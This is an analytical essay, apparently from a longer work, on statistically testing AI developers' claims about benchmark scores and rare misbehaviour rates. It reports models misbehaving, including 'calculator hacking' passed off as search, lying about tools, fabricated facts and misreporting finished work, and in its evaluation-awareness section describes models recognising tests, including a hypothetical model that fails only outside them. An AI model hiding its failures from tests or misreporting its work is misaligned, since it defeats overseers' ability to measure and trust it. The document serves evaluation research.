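Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In 12 of them, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts, and the simulation was right in all four.

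The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others. Anyone who knows roughly which ones are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2. A correlation is also unaffected by any error that all the forecasts share, so doubling every forecast would leave it unchanged.

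The data did not support the researchers' registered hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7, but the observed rate was 35.2.

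### The score is a Bayes factor

To score a forecast rate $p$ after observing $K$ incidents in $N$ replies, Williams and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL}(p)=-\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

A lower score means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. This is a form of the logarithmic score, which rewards honest forecasts. A forecast of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad score after a single incident, so the researchers add half an incident to each count before turning it into a forecast.

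Suppose that one forecast gives a rate of $p$ and another gives $q$. Both are fixed numbers with nothing left to adjust, so neither hypothesis needs a prior distribution, and the marginal likelihood is simply the likelihood. The difference between the total scores is therefore the logarithm of a Bayes factor:

$$\text{NLL}(q)-\text{NLL}(p)=\ln\frac{P(K\mid p)}{P(K\mid q)}=\ln B.$$

The study publishes the differences per reply. The last column below shows these differences multiplied by 700,000, the approximate number of GPT-5.4 conversations. On this scale, 4.6 corresponds to odds of 100 to 1.

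| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | Observed for GPT-5.4 | $\ln B$ for the simulation over GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 13 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | −53 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | −399 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 682 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | −697 |
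| All 20 categories | | | | −452 |

*Rates per 100,000 replies, from Williams and colleagues. The last column assumes 700,000 independent replies.*

The total corresponds to odds of about $10^{196}$ to 1 against the simulation. Leaving out fabricated facts would reverse this to about $10^{106}$ to 1 in its favour. A typing error in the registered analysis gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and with that figure the total would have favoured the simulation by more than $10^{475}$ to 1.

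The odds are so extreme because both sets of rates are wrong, and 700,000 replies are enough to show which is closer. For extremism, the simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5, and GPT-5.2's rate was too low by a factor of 5. The data favour the simulation by about 14,000 to 1, although neither number would have been much use to a safety team.

The researchers' own test avoids this problem by treating the categories, rather than the replies, as the data. It applies every combination of plus and minus signs to the 20 differences in score and counts how often the average favours the simulation at least as much as the real one does. This happened in 66% of the combinations. The test checks whether the simulation tends to beat the old rates across different kinds of misbehaviour, and the 20 mixed results give no sign that it does.

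### More data against a nearly correct forecast

The same thing happens when a tester checks one forecast by itself. Suppose a developer forecasts 10 incidents per 100,000 replies and the observed rate is 15. With $E$ incidents expected and $K$ observed, the best-fitting rate beats the forecast by a likelihood ratio of

$$\left(\frac{K}{E}\right)^{K}e^{-(K-E)}.$$

For 100,000 replies, $E$ is 10, $K$ is 15, and the ratio is about 3. For a million replies with the same two rates, the ratio is the first one, before rounding, raised to the tenth power, or about 50,000. $K$ is 50% above the forecast $E$ in both cases, so a safety team would have the same reason to care.

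That ratio is the worst case for the forecast, because it uses a rate chosen after seeing the data. For an ordinary Bayes factor, we can use an alternative in which the true rate lies anywhere from a tenth of the forecast to ten times the forecast, with each doubling equally likely. The fourth column below gives the resulting Bayes factor for the exact forecast.

| Replies | Incidents expected and observed | Best-fitting rate over forecast | Bayes factor for the exact forecast | Bayes factor for "within a factor of two" |
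|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 and 15 | 3 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 700,000 | 70 and 105 | 1,900 | 0.01 | 2,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 and 150 | 50,000 | 0.0004 | 24,000 |

With 100,000 replies, the data slightly favour the exact forecast. With a million, they count against it by about 2,200 to 1.

The last column replaces exact equality with a tolerance of a factor of two, so the claim is now that the true rate lies between 5 and 20 per 100,000. The alternative covers the rest of the original range. More data now strengthen the case for the forecast, because they make it clearer that the true rate is near 15. If the observed rate were 25, the evidence against the claim would grow from 2.3 to 1 with 100,000 replies to about 1,200 to 1 with a million.

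OpenAI's real forecasts show the same conflict. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level rejects 15 of the 20 if it assumes that each forecast is exact and that the sample is 700,000 independent replies. But 15 of the 20 are within a factor of two of the observed rate, including ten of the rejected ones. One of those ten is the harassment forecast of 36.5. The data favour the best-fitting rate over that forecast by more than $10^{24}$ to 1, but the Bayes factor for "within a factor of two" is about 2,000 in the forecast's favour.

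Exact equality is also a poor hypothesis here because a deployed model may not have a single true rate. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts during this time, which may explain part of the variation. Whatever the cause, a test with a tolerance narrower than the usual variation between weeks would fail a forecast just because of the week in which the rate was measured.

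### A tolerance for GPT-5's score

The same change is possible for benchmark scores. Epoch AI measured GPT-5 at 84.5% on GPQA Diamond, 1.2 points below OpenAI's claim. That difference gave a Bayes factor of 2.2 for exact equality against the 5-point bell curve.

Now suppose a difference of up to 3 points counts as agreement. The 5-point bell curve gives a 45% chance that the true score is within 3 points of the claim. Epoch AI's measurement raises that chance to 82%. The odds rise from 0.82 to 4.4, so the Bayes factor is 5.4.

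The evidence for the claim is stronger than before because the tolerance makes the claim easier to satisfy. In the exact test, the alternative included errors of a point or two, which predict a measured 84.5% about as well as the claim does. With the tolerance, these errors count as agreement, so the alternative includes only larger ones.

The advantage grows with better measurements. Suppose the developer and the tester each ran the benchmark often enough to reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.5 points, and the gap stayed at 1.2 points. The evidence on exact equality, which was 2.2 to 1 in favour, would become 1.7 to 1 against. The evidence for agreement within 3 points would rise from 5.4 to 1 in favour to about 9,000 to 1.

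Even with a 3-point tolerance, the evidence still goes against a claim that is far off. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10 points below Anthropic's claim, and the tolerance reduces the evidence against that claim only from 31:1 to 17:1.

### When exact equality is close enough

Statisticians have long known that exact hypotheses are rarely true. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, use the example of the hypothesis that vitamin C has no effect on the common cold. They write that vitamin C surely has some effect, though perhaps a minuscule one, so the real hypothesis is that the effect is close to zero. They still defend testing for an effect of exactly zero as an approximation, because the researcher then doesn't have to decide how wide "close to zero" is or how to spread the probability inside that range, both of which are hard.

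They find that exact equality is a fair approximation when the whole interval that counts as agreement is no wider than about half a standard error. For GPT-5, half a standard error is 1.1 points, which allows a tolerance of about half a point on either side of the claim. That tolerance gives a Bayes factor of 2.5, close to the 2.2 for exact equality. A 3-point tolerance makes the interval almost three standard errors wide, and its Bayes factor differs from the one for exact equality by a factor of 2.5.

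The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, but the tolerance stays the same, so exact equality eventually stops being a good approximation to the interval the researcher had in mind. Berger and Delampady use this to answer the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a large experiment gives a p-value of 0.05, which rejects exact equality, and a posterior probability that strongly supports it. The approximation has already failed in a sample that large. When the researcher tests the interval itself, the p-value and the posterior probability are often similar. Casella and Berger (1987) replied that the precise hypotheses this defence covers are not common in practice.

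The defence doesn't apply to OpenAI's forecasts. With 15 incidents, the standard error is about a quarter of the observed rate, while a factor-of-two interval runs from half the forecast to double it. Exact equality would be a fair approximation only in a sample so small that it would probably contain no incidents.

### Equivalence tests

Researchers who prefer p-values can use a tolerance $m$ in an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that two quantities differ by at least $m$, rather than that they are equal as in an ordinary test, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than $m$. The usual version is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above $+m$ and one to rule out a difference below $-m$. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

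GPT-5 fails this test at a tolerance of 3 points (p = 0.21). The 90% interval for its true score runs from 4.8 points below the claim to 2.4 points above it, so it extends past the tolerance on the low side. This failure is compatible with a Bayes factor of 5.4 in favour of agreement, because raising the probability of agreement from 45% to 82% is evidence but does not meet a 5% error standard.

A third approach, the region of practical equivalence, accepts a claim if the 95% range of the posterior distribution lies within the tolerance. For GPT-5, that range runs from 5.0 points below the claim to 2.9 above, so this approach is also inconclusive. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) notes that researchers have treated this approach and the Bayes factor as distinct procedures, although both can test the same interval.

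Equivalence tests put the burden of proof on whoever claims that two results agree. A small, noisy evaluation easily passes an ordinary test because it can't detect a difference, but it fails an equivalence test for the same reason. But a failure may mean either a real difference or too little data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) analysed 1,707 comparisons from public test results. Each was between a language model and a version compressed to run more cheaply, on a single task. At a tolerance of 2 points, about 71% of the comparisons showed neither equivalence nor a detectable difference. A Bayes factor would at least show whether the data in each of these favoured equivalence or a difference, but calculating it requires choosing a prior.

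Singh also gives a formula for the number of questions an equivalence test needs. If two sets of results differ on a share $d$ of the questions, and the true gap between the scores is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2 d.$$

In the earlier example of a model tested twice on 198 questions, about 18 results changed, so $d$ is 9%. A 3-point tolerance then requires about 625 questions, three times as many as GPQA Diamond has. If the developer and the tester use the same questions, they can make up for the missing ones with repeated runs, and four runs each would be enough. If the true gap were 1 point, they would need eight runs each.

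The tester can avoid choosing a tolerance by reporting the smallest one at which a claim would pass, leaving readers to decide whether a difference of that size matters. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this so that the researchers don't make the choice. For the eight models that Epoch AI compared, the smallest tolerance ranges from 3.8 points for Grok 4 to 7.4 for Llama 4 Maverick, so none of the eight claims would pass at 3 points. With the corrected standard error estimated earlier, the claim for Grok 4 would pass at 2.8.

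### Who should set the tolerance

That decision belongs to the person who will act on the result. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) gives the example of a school district considering a reading app. Before the trial, the district decides that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licences and the teachers' time. The figure comes from the district's budget, not from the data or the app's maker. A company choosing between two AI models might ignore a 3-point difference on a science benchmark, while a regulator whose rules take effect at a score of 85% might care about a single point.

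Recent AI studies justify their tolerances in different ways:

- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. It also reports results for 5 and 7 points.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points, because the gap between its stronger and weaker groups of models is 30 to 48 points.
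- *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses 10 points to match the width of its difficulty levels. Four models scored detectably differently in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, and the study still counts them as equivalent.

A reader must know the purpose to judge whether a 10-point tolerance is too generous. None of these reasons would automatically apply to a developer's claim, and the error in the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall within that tolerance.

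Analysts also have to set the tolerance before they see the data. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) recommends this for any yes-or-no decision, and GPT-5's score is an example of why it matters.

| Tolerance | Bayes factor for GPT-5's claim |
|---|---|
| Exact equality | 2.2 |
| 1 point | 2.7 |
| 3 points | 5.4 |
| 5 points | 18 |
| 10 points | 12,000 |

A developer who had seen the measurement could pick a tolerance of 10 points and report overwhelming evidence of agreement. The evidence would be genuine, but the claim it supported already had a 95% chance under the 5-point bell curve. A hostile tester with a very precise measurement could do the reverse by demanding agreement within a tenth of a point.

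Developers rarely state a tolerance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none gave a numerical tolerance in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave results measured afterwards. The choice of tolerance changed the result of Singh's own audit. An earlier version used each developer's largest reported difference as the tolerance and found that four of the evaluations were too small to support their claims. Singh later withdrew that result, because a measured difference is not a standard that anyone set, and returned to the 2-point tolerance fixed at the start. With that tolerance, only one of the 11 claims that could be assessed had an evaluation that was too small.

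OpenAI's registered plan for GPT-5.4 specified how to compare the simulation with other forecasts, but not how far off a forecast could be and still succeed. The factor of two used here was therefore chosen after the results were known. By that standard, 15 of the simulation's forecasts succeed, compared with 13 for GPT-5.2's rates. With a factor of three, the counts are 17 and 16.

The choice of units can matter as much as the size of the tolerance. The system card's first harassment forecast was that 99.9534% of replies would comply, and the observed share was 99.9366%. The difference is less than 0.02 percentage points, but the violation rate was over a third higher than forecast. A tolerance of 1 percentage point, which would be strict for a benchmark score, would pass all 20 of OpenAI's final forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking that was too low by a factor of 21. For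 rare failures, the tolerance should therefore be a ratio. Williams and colleagues similarly measure their errors as ratios because they care about errors large enough to materially change the expected number of incidents. A safety team might also set a tighter tolerance for forecasts that are too low than for those that are too high.

A developer who knows the tolerance can also exploit it. If the tolerance is 3 points, the developer could inflate every score by 2 points and expect most of its claims to pass. The remedy is a second, tighter tolerance for the average gap across many claims, where chance errors largely cancel but inflation does not. In Epoch AI's eight comparisons, with each model weighted by the precision of its measurement as before, the claims were 0.7 points too high on average, with a standard error of 0.9. If the errors are independent, an equivalence test on this weighted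 average would pass at any tolerance above 2.2 points, even though no single claim passes at 3.

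## Safety claims about rare failures

With a tolerance of 3 points, a benchmark score can be up to 3 points above or below its claimed value. Most safety claims set a limit on one side only. If a developer claims that a model fails at most 1% of the time and an outsider finds a rate of 0.2%, the finding is consistent with the claim.

"No failures found" is harder to check because it describes a past test and gives no rate. Suppose a developer ran 100 trials without a failure, and an outsider runs 100 more of the same kind. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first test, the outsider has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one failure, even though the developer reported the truth and the model hasn't changed. To make the claim testable, the developer must state the number of trials and the highest failure rate they are willing to defend.

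### No failures in 100 trials

Suppose an independent tester sees no failures in 100 trials and wants to know how well this supports "at most 1%". The claim is an interval hypothesis, $H_0:\theta\le 0.01$, where $\theta$ is the failure rate, and the alternative is $H_1:\theta>0.01$. With a uniform prior on $\theta$, the probability that the rate is at most $r$ after $n$ clean trials is

$$P(\theta\le r\mid 0\text{ failures in }n)=1-(1-r)^{n+1}.$$

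For $r=0.01$ and $n=100$, this probability is 64%. Under the uniform prior, the claim had a 1% chance of being true, because rates from 0 to 1% make up a hundredth of the range. The odds have risen from 1:99 to about 1.76:1, so the Bayes factor is 174. Jeffreys would have called that decisive, but the claim still has a 36% chance of being false.

The Bayes factor is so large because the alternative includes many models that fail often. A clean test has a 63% probability under the claim, averaged over failure rates from 0 to 1%, but only 0.36% under the alternative. The alternative spreads its probability evenly over rates from 1% to 100%, so about half of it goes to models that fail more often than they succeed. The 100 trials rule out those models, but they are much less useful for telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, since a model that fails 2% of the time would still pass all 100 trials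 13% of the time.

The Jeffreys prior, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2, puts more probability near 0 and 1. It gives the claim a 6.4% chance before the test. After the clean test the posterior probability is 84%, but the Bayes factor is only about 80. Changing the prior has halved the Bayes factor but raised the posterior probability, because the prior odds increased by a larger factor than the Bayes factor fell.

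Someone deciding whether to use the model needs the posterior probability, calculated from a prior they actually believe, because the consequences depend on how often the model fails, not on how badly some alternative predicted the test. Combining the factor of 174 with even prior odds gives a probability of 99.4%, but that figure is right only for someone who thinks a model that breaks the 1% limit is as likely to fail 90% of the time as 2%.

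A more believable prior might put 50% probability on the claim and the other 50% on true rates between 1% and 5%. The Bayes factor is then 7.1, and the claim's posterior probability is 88%.

If every failure does about the same harm, the expected failure rate matters more than the probability that the rate is below 1%. After 100 trials with no failures, the expected rate is 0.98% with the uniform prior and 0.50% with the Jeffreys prior. Over a million uses, those rates give about 9,800 and 5,000 expected failures.

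### Three failures in 100 trials

Now suppose that the tester sees three failures. The table compares the two results under all three priors.

| Prior | Chance of "at most 1%" beforehand | Bayes factor, 0 failures | Posterior, 0 failures | Bayes factor, 3 failures | Posterior, 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1% | 174 | 64% | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| Jeffreys | 6.4% | 80 | 84% | 0.60 | 3.9% |
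| Even odds, 1% to 5% if wrong | 50% | 7.1 | 88% | 0.10 | 9% |

With the uniform prior, three failures in 100 trials count as evidence *for* a failure rate of at most 1%. The arithmetic is correct. Three failures are unlikely if the rate is at most 1%, but they are even less likely under the alternative, which predicts about 50 failures on average. The Jeffreys prior gives weak evidence against the claim, and the more believable alternative makes the evidence 10 to 1 against it.

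The posterior probabilities are much closer together, and the claim is probably false under every prior in the table. A developer who published only the first Bayes factor could truthfully say that the data favoured the claim, while leaving out that the claim's posterior probability was below 2%.

An ordinary significance test doesn't help much here either. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would produce three or more failures in about 8% of such tests, so the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

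### From one in a hundred to one in ten million

To make the posterior probability of the claim at least 95% with a uniform prior, a tester needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

trials, all of them clean. The same rule appears in Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, in a different form. They note that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

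| Claimed maximum failure rate | Clean trials, uniform prior | Clean trials, Jeffreys prior | Clean trials, even odds | Bayes factor at 95%, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 298 | 191 | 173 | 1,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 19,000 | 17,000 | 190,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 19 million | 17 million | 190 million |

*Trials needed for a posterior probability of 95%. The even-odds column assumes that a wrong claim is off by a factor of up to five.*

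The choice of prior changes the number of trials by less than a factor of two. The Bayes factor in the last column grows by a factor of 100,000 from the first row to the last, although the conclusion is equally firm in each row. This happens because the uniform prior assigns almost no probability to a small failure rate.

With the uniform prior, a tester who sees one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, compared with 30,000 for a tester who sees none.

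These numbers are a problem even for OpenAI. Williams and colleagues, who replayed real conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Its chance of appearing would be 9.5%. If no such failure appeared, the uniform prior would give a Bayes factor of about a million in favor of the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million, but the claim's posterior probability would be only 9.5%.

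A clean result also depends on somebody noticing the failures. If a grader misses half of them, the tester needs twice as many trials. The problem is worse when nobody knows what to look for. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate, and they defined that rate $\theta^*$ as the smallest one satisfying

$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(N,\theta^*)<m\big)\le\frac{\alpha}{M}.$$

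Here $N$ is about 700,000, the number of conversations sampled. They assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least $m=10$ times, allowed for up to $M=10$ kinds of new behaviour, and accepted a total chance $\alpha$ of 5% of missing one. The resulting upper bound is 2.86 per 100,000, or about 1 in 35,000. Dividing 3 by 700,000 would have given about 1 in 230,000.

The audit found nothing new, so it did not refute the hypothesis. But there is little evidence for the assumption about what the audit detects. Williams and colleagues cite one success, the detection of "calculator hacking" that appeared with GPT-5.1, and concede that this behaviour was relatively common.

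For rarer failures, they suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then reweighting the results to correct for this. Suppose all of a model's failures occur in one recognisable kind of conversation, which makes up a thousandth of its use. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10 million then means a rate of 1 in 10,000 within that kind, so 30,000 trials of that kind without a failure could support the claim, instead of 30 million across all use. The smaller number is enough only if the model never fails in other kinds of conversation. Old conversations also can't reveal failures that depend on something only the new model can do, and Williams and colleagues say that reweighting would not fix this.

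### When the test is recognisable as a test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. A model that can recognise a test might behave better during it.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real conversations, simulated ones and various standard tests. They gave each transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, or for "metagaming" (reasoning about the oversight process).

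| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

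*Selected results from Williams and colleagues. Reward hacking means getting a high mark without doing the task as intended.*

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column shows what the model can recognise when asked. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 thinks about this unprompted, and the second column is far lower. The researchers didn't measure how much a model's failure rate changes when it suspects a test, but their monitors more often judged that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated use.

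A hypothetical model might never fail when the detector would call the conversation a test, and fail 3% of the time otherwise. In real use its failure rate would be 2.8%. In 10,000 tests for scheming, only about one transcript would not be labeled a test, so the tester would have a 97% chance of seeing no failures. After seeing none, a tester who started with a uniform prior would be practically certain that the failure rate was below 1%. A second tester who ran another 10,000 trials of the same kind would almost certainly reach the same wrong conclusion.

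More trials can't correct this error, because it is the same in each one. The shared sensor fault in the damping example made a second reading nearly worthless for the same reason. Anthropic lists the problem among the limitations of its safety case in its *Risk Report* (2026), under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

Simulated use is the best available answer, since the detector labelled it as a test about as rarely as real use. Realistic simulation is harder when a model works as an agent, because it must include something realistic for the model's tools to act on. OpenAI's researchers had another language model invent the tools' responses, and asked a third to pick the real transcript from each pair of real and simulated ones. With no extra help for the simulator, the third model picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time. After the researchers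 gave the simulator the original transcript, a matching copy of the code and records of past tool calls, among other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. That result comes from programming work by OpenAI's employees, and nobody outside the company has the transcripts.

Agreement between two very different tests can also mislead. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 old chat messages, and used GPT-5.4 to judge how often each model misbehaved. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke dangerous behaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two methods ordered 53 of 55 pairs the same way.

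The close agreement between the two rankings may mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a less favourable explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as invented facts and poor judgement about what to refuse. They don't know which is right. If the second is, the agreement would be almost no evidence about rare, dangerous failures, because neither ranking would be measuring them.

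### What outsiders lose with public data

An independent tester can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. The nearest substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users shared them in return for free access to the models. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, had three newer models write the final reply in each, and compared the resulting failure rates with those in real use. The rates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

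That is a smaller loss than one might expect from chats two or three years out of date, but it is an average, and individual estimates vary widely. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison of five models, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An outsider who measured 10 failures per 100,000 replies could say only that the rate in use was probably between about 1 and 110 per 100,000.

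This raises the number of clean trials a claim needs. To support a real rate of at most 1 in 10,000 when the test might understate it by a factor of 2.44, the tester has to show a test rate of at most 1 in 24,400, which takes about 73,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. A factor of 1.75 would take about 52,000, and a factor of 11 about 330,000. WildChat is too small to support a claim of 1 in 10 million.

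The errors are largest for misbehaviour connected with agents, which many people would most like outsiders to check. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six kinds of this misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, and found errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and 3% of the sample was a single message saying hello.

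Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, a difference that could be chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger effect for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled without the reasoning, presumably because a grader has to know what the model was unsure of.

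All these error factors come from OpenAI's models. WildChat is made of ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well, but only those companies have the data to check.

### Claims with no common quantity

For some of the most important safety claims, a tester has nothing to count. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. The report doesn't attach a number to "very unlikely", and a tester can't calculate how probable any set of trial results would be if the claim were true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's report. They could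 check its reasoning, but their agreement with it would not be a second measurement.

Anthropic's claim about how much AI speeds up its research looks more promising because it contains a number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold in the company's safety policy as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

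METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one, and published its review in November. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

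The estimate of 1.97 is within any reasonable tolerance of the threshold of 2, but the public report reduced this uncertain estimate to a plain "not yet". Stating even a rough probability of exceeding 2 would have avoided this problem.

If Anthropic's claim differed from METR's estimate, a Bayes factor couldn't show whether Anthropic was wrong or the two organisations had measured different things. Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. That estimate concerns well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns overall progress. The earlier period may also not be the baseline in Anthropic's policy, and the August report covered earlier models.

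Even the part that rests on benchmarks is imprecise. Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fitted the data about equally well. So the ratio could be above or below 2 depending on the modelling assumptions alone.

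Surveys of staff are no substitute for tests. Anthropic's February report argued that the risk was low based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had outgrown the available tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. By October, staff answering informal polls estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 2. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

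Outsiders can't resolve the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the benchmark estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included models that Anthropic had not released, which nobody outside the company can run.

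## Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two scores on the same benchmark can come from measuring different things, just as two estimates of how much AI speeds up research can. A Bayes factor for a claimed score assumes that both sides tested the same model with equivalent set-ups, and that the tester described the noise correctly. A low value is evidence against the combination of the claimed score and these assumptions, rather than against the score alone.

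### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved a little over 25% of them, while the best earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Epoch AI then tested the public version and found that it solved about 10% of the problems.

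OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, so the scores correspond to about 45 and 29 correct answers. The common-rate test used earlier for GPT-5 also works for sets of different sizes:

$$B=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{n_1+n_2+1}\cdot\frac{\binom{n_1}{a}\binom{n_2}{b}}{\binom{n_1+n_2}{a+b}}.$$

With $n_1=180$, $a=45$, $n_2=290$ and $b=29$, the Bayes factor is 0.00126, or about 800 to 1 against a single success rate. A bell-curve alternative with a standard deviation of 5 points gives about 130 to 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference under either alternative.

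These odds don't carry over to the statement "OpenAI reported its score correctly". Suppose that, if OpenAI's report was correct, there was still a probability $q$ that the two sides had tested different models or used different set-ups. Suppose also that such a difference would make the two scores as unrelated as the alternative hypothesis does. The Bayes factor for the report is then

$$B_{\text{report}}=(1-q)B+q.$$

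The evidence against the report falls from 800:1 to about 10:1 if $q$ is 10%, and to 2:1 if $q$ is 50%. More problems would not strengthen the evidence further, because $B_{\text{report}}$ can't go below $q$.

For o3, $q$ was close to 1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, had tested o3 before its release. It said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three more possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used better agent software, more computing power per problem, or an easier set of problems.

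The choice of problems alone probably can't explain the gap. If Epoch AI's 290 problems included all of OpenAI's 180, a model that solved 45 of the 180 would have scored 15.5% on the larger set even if it had failed every other problem.

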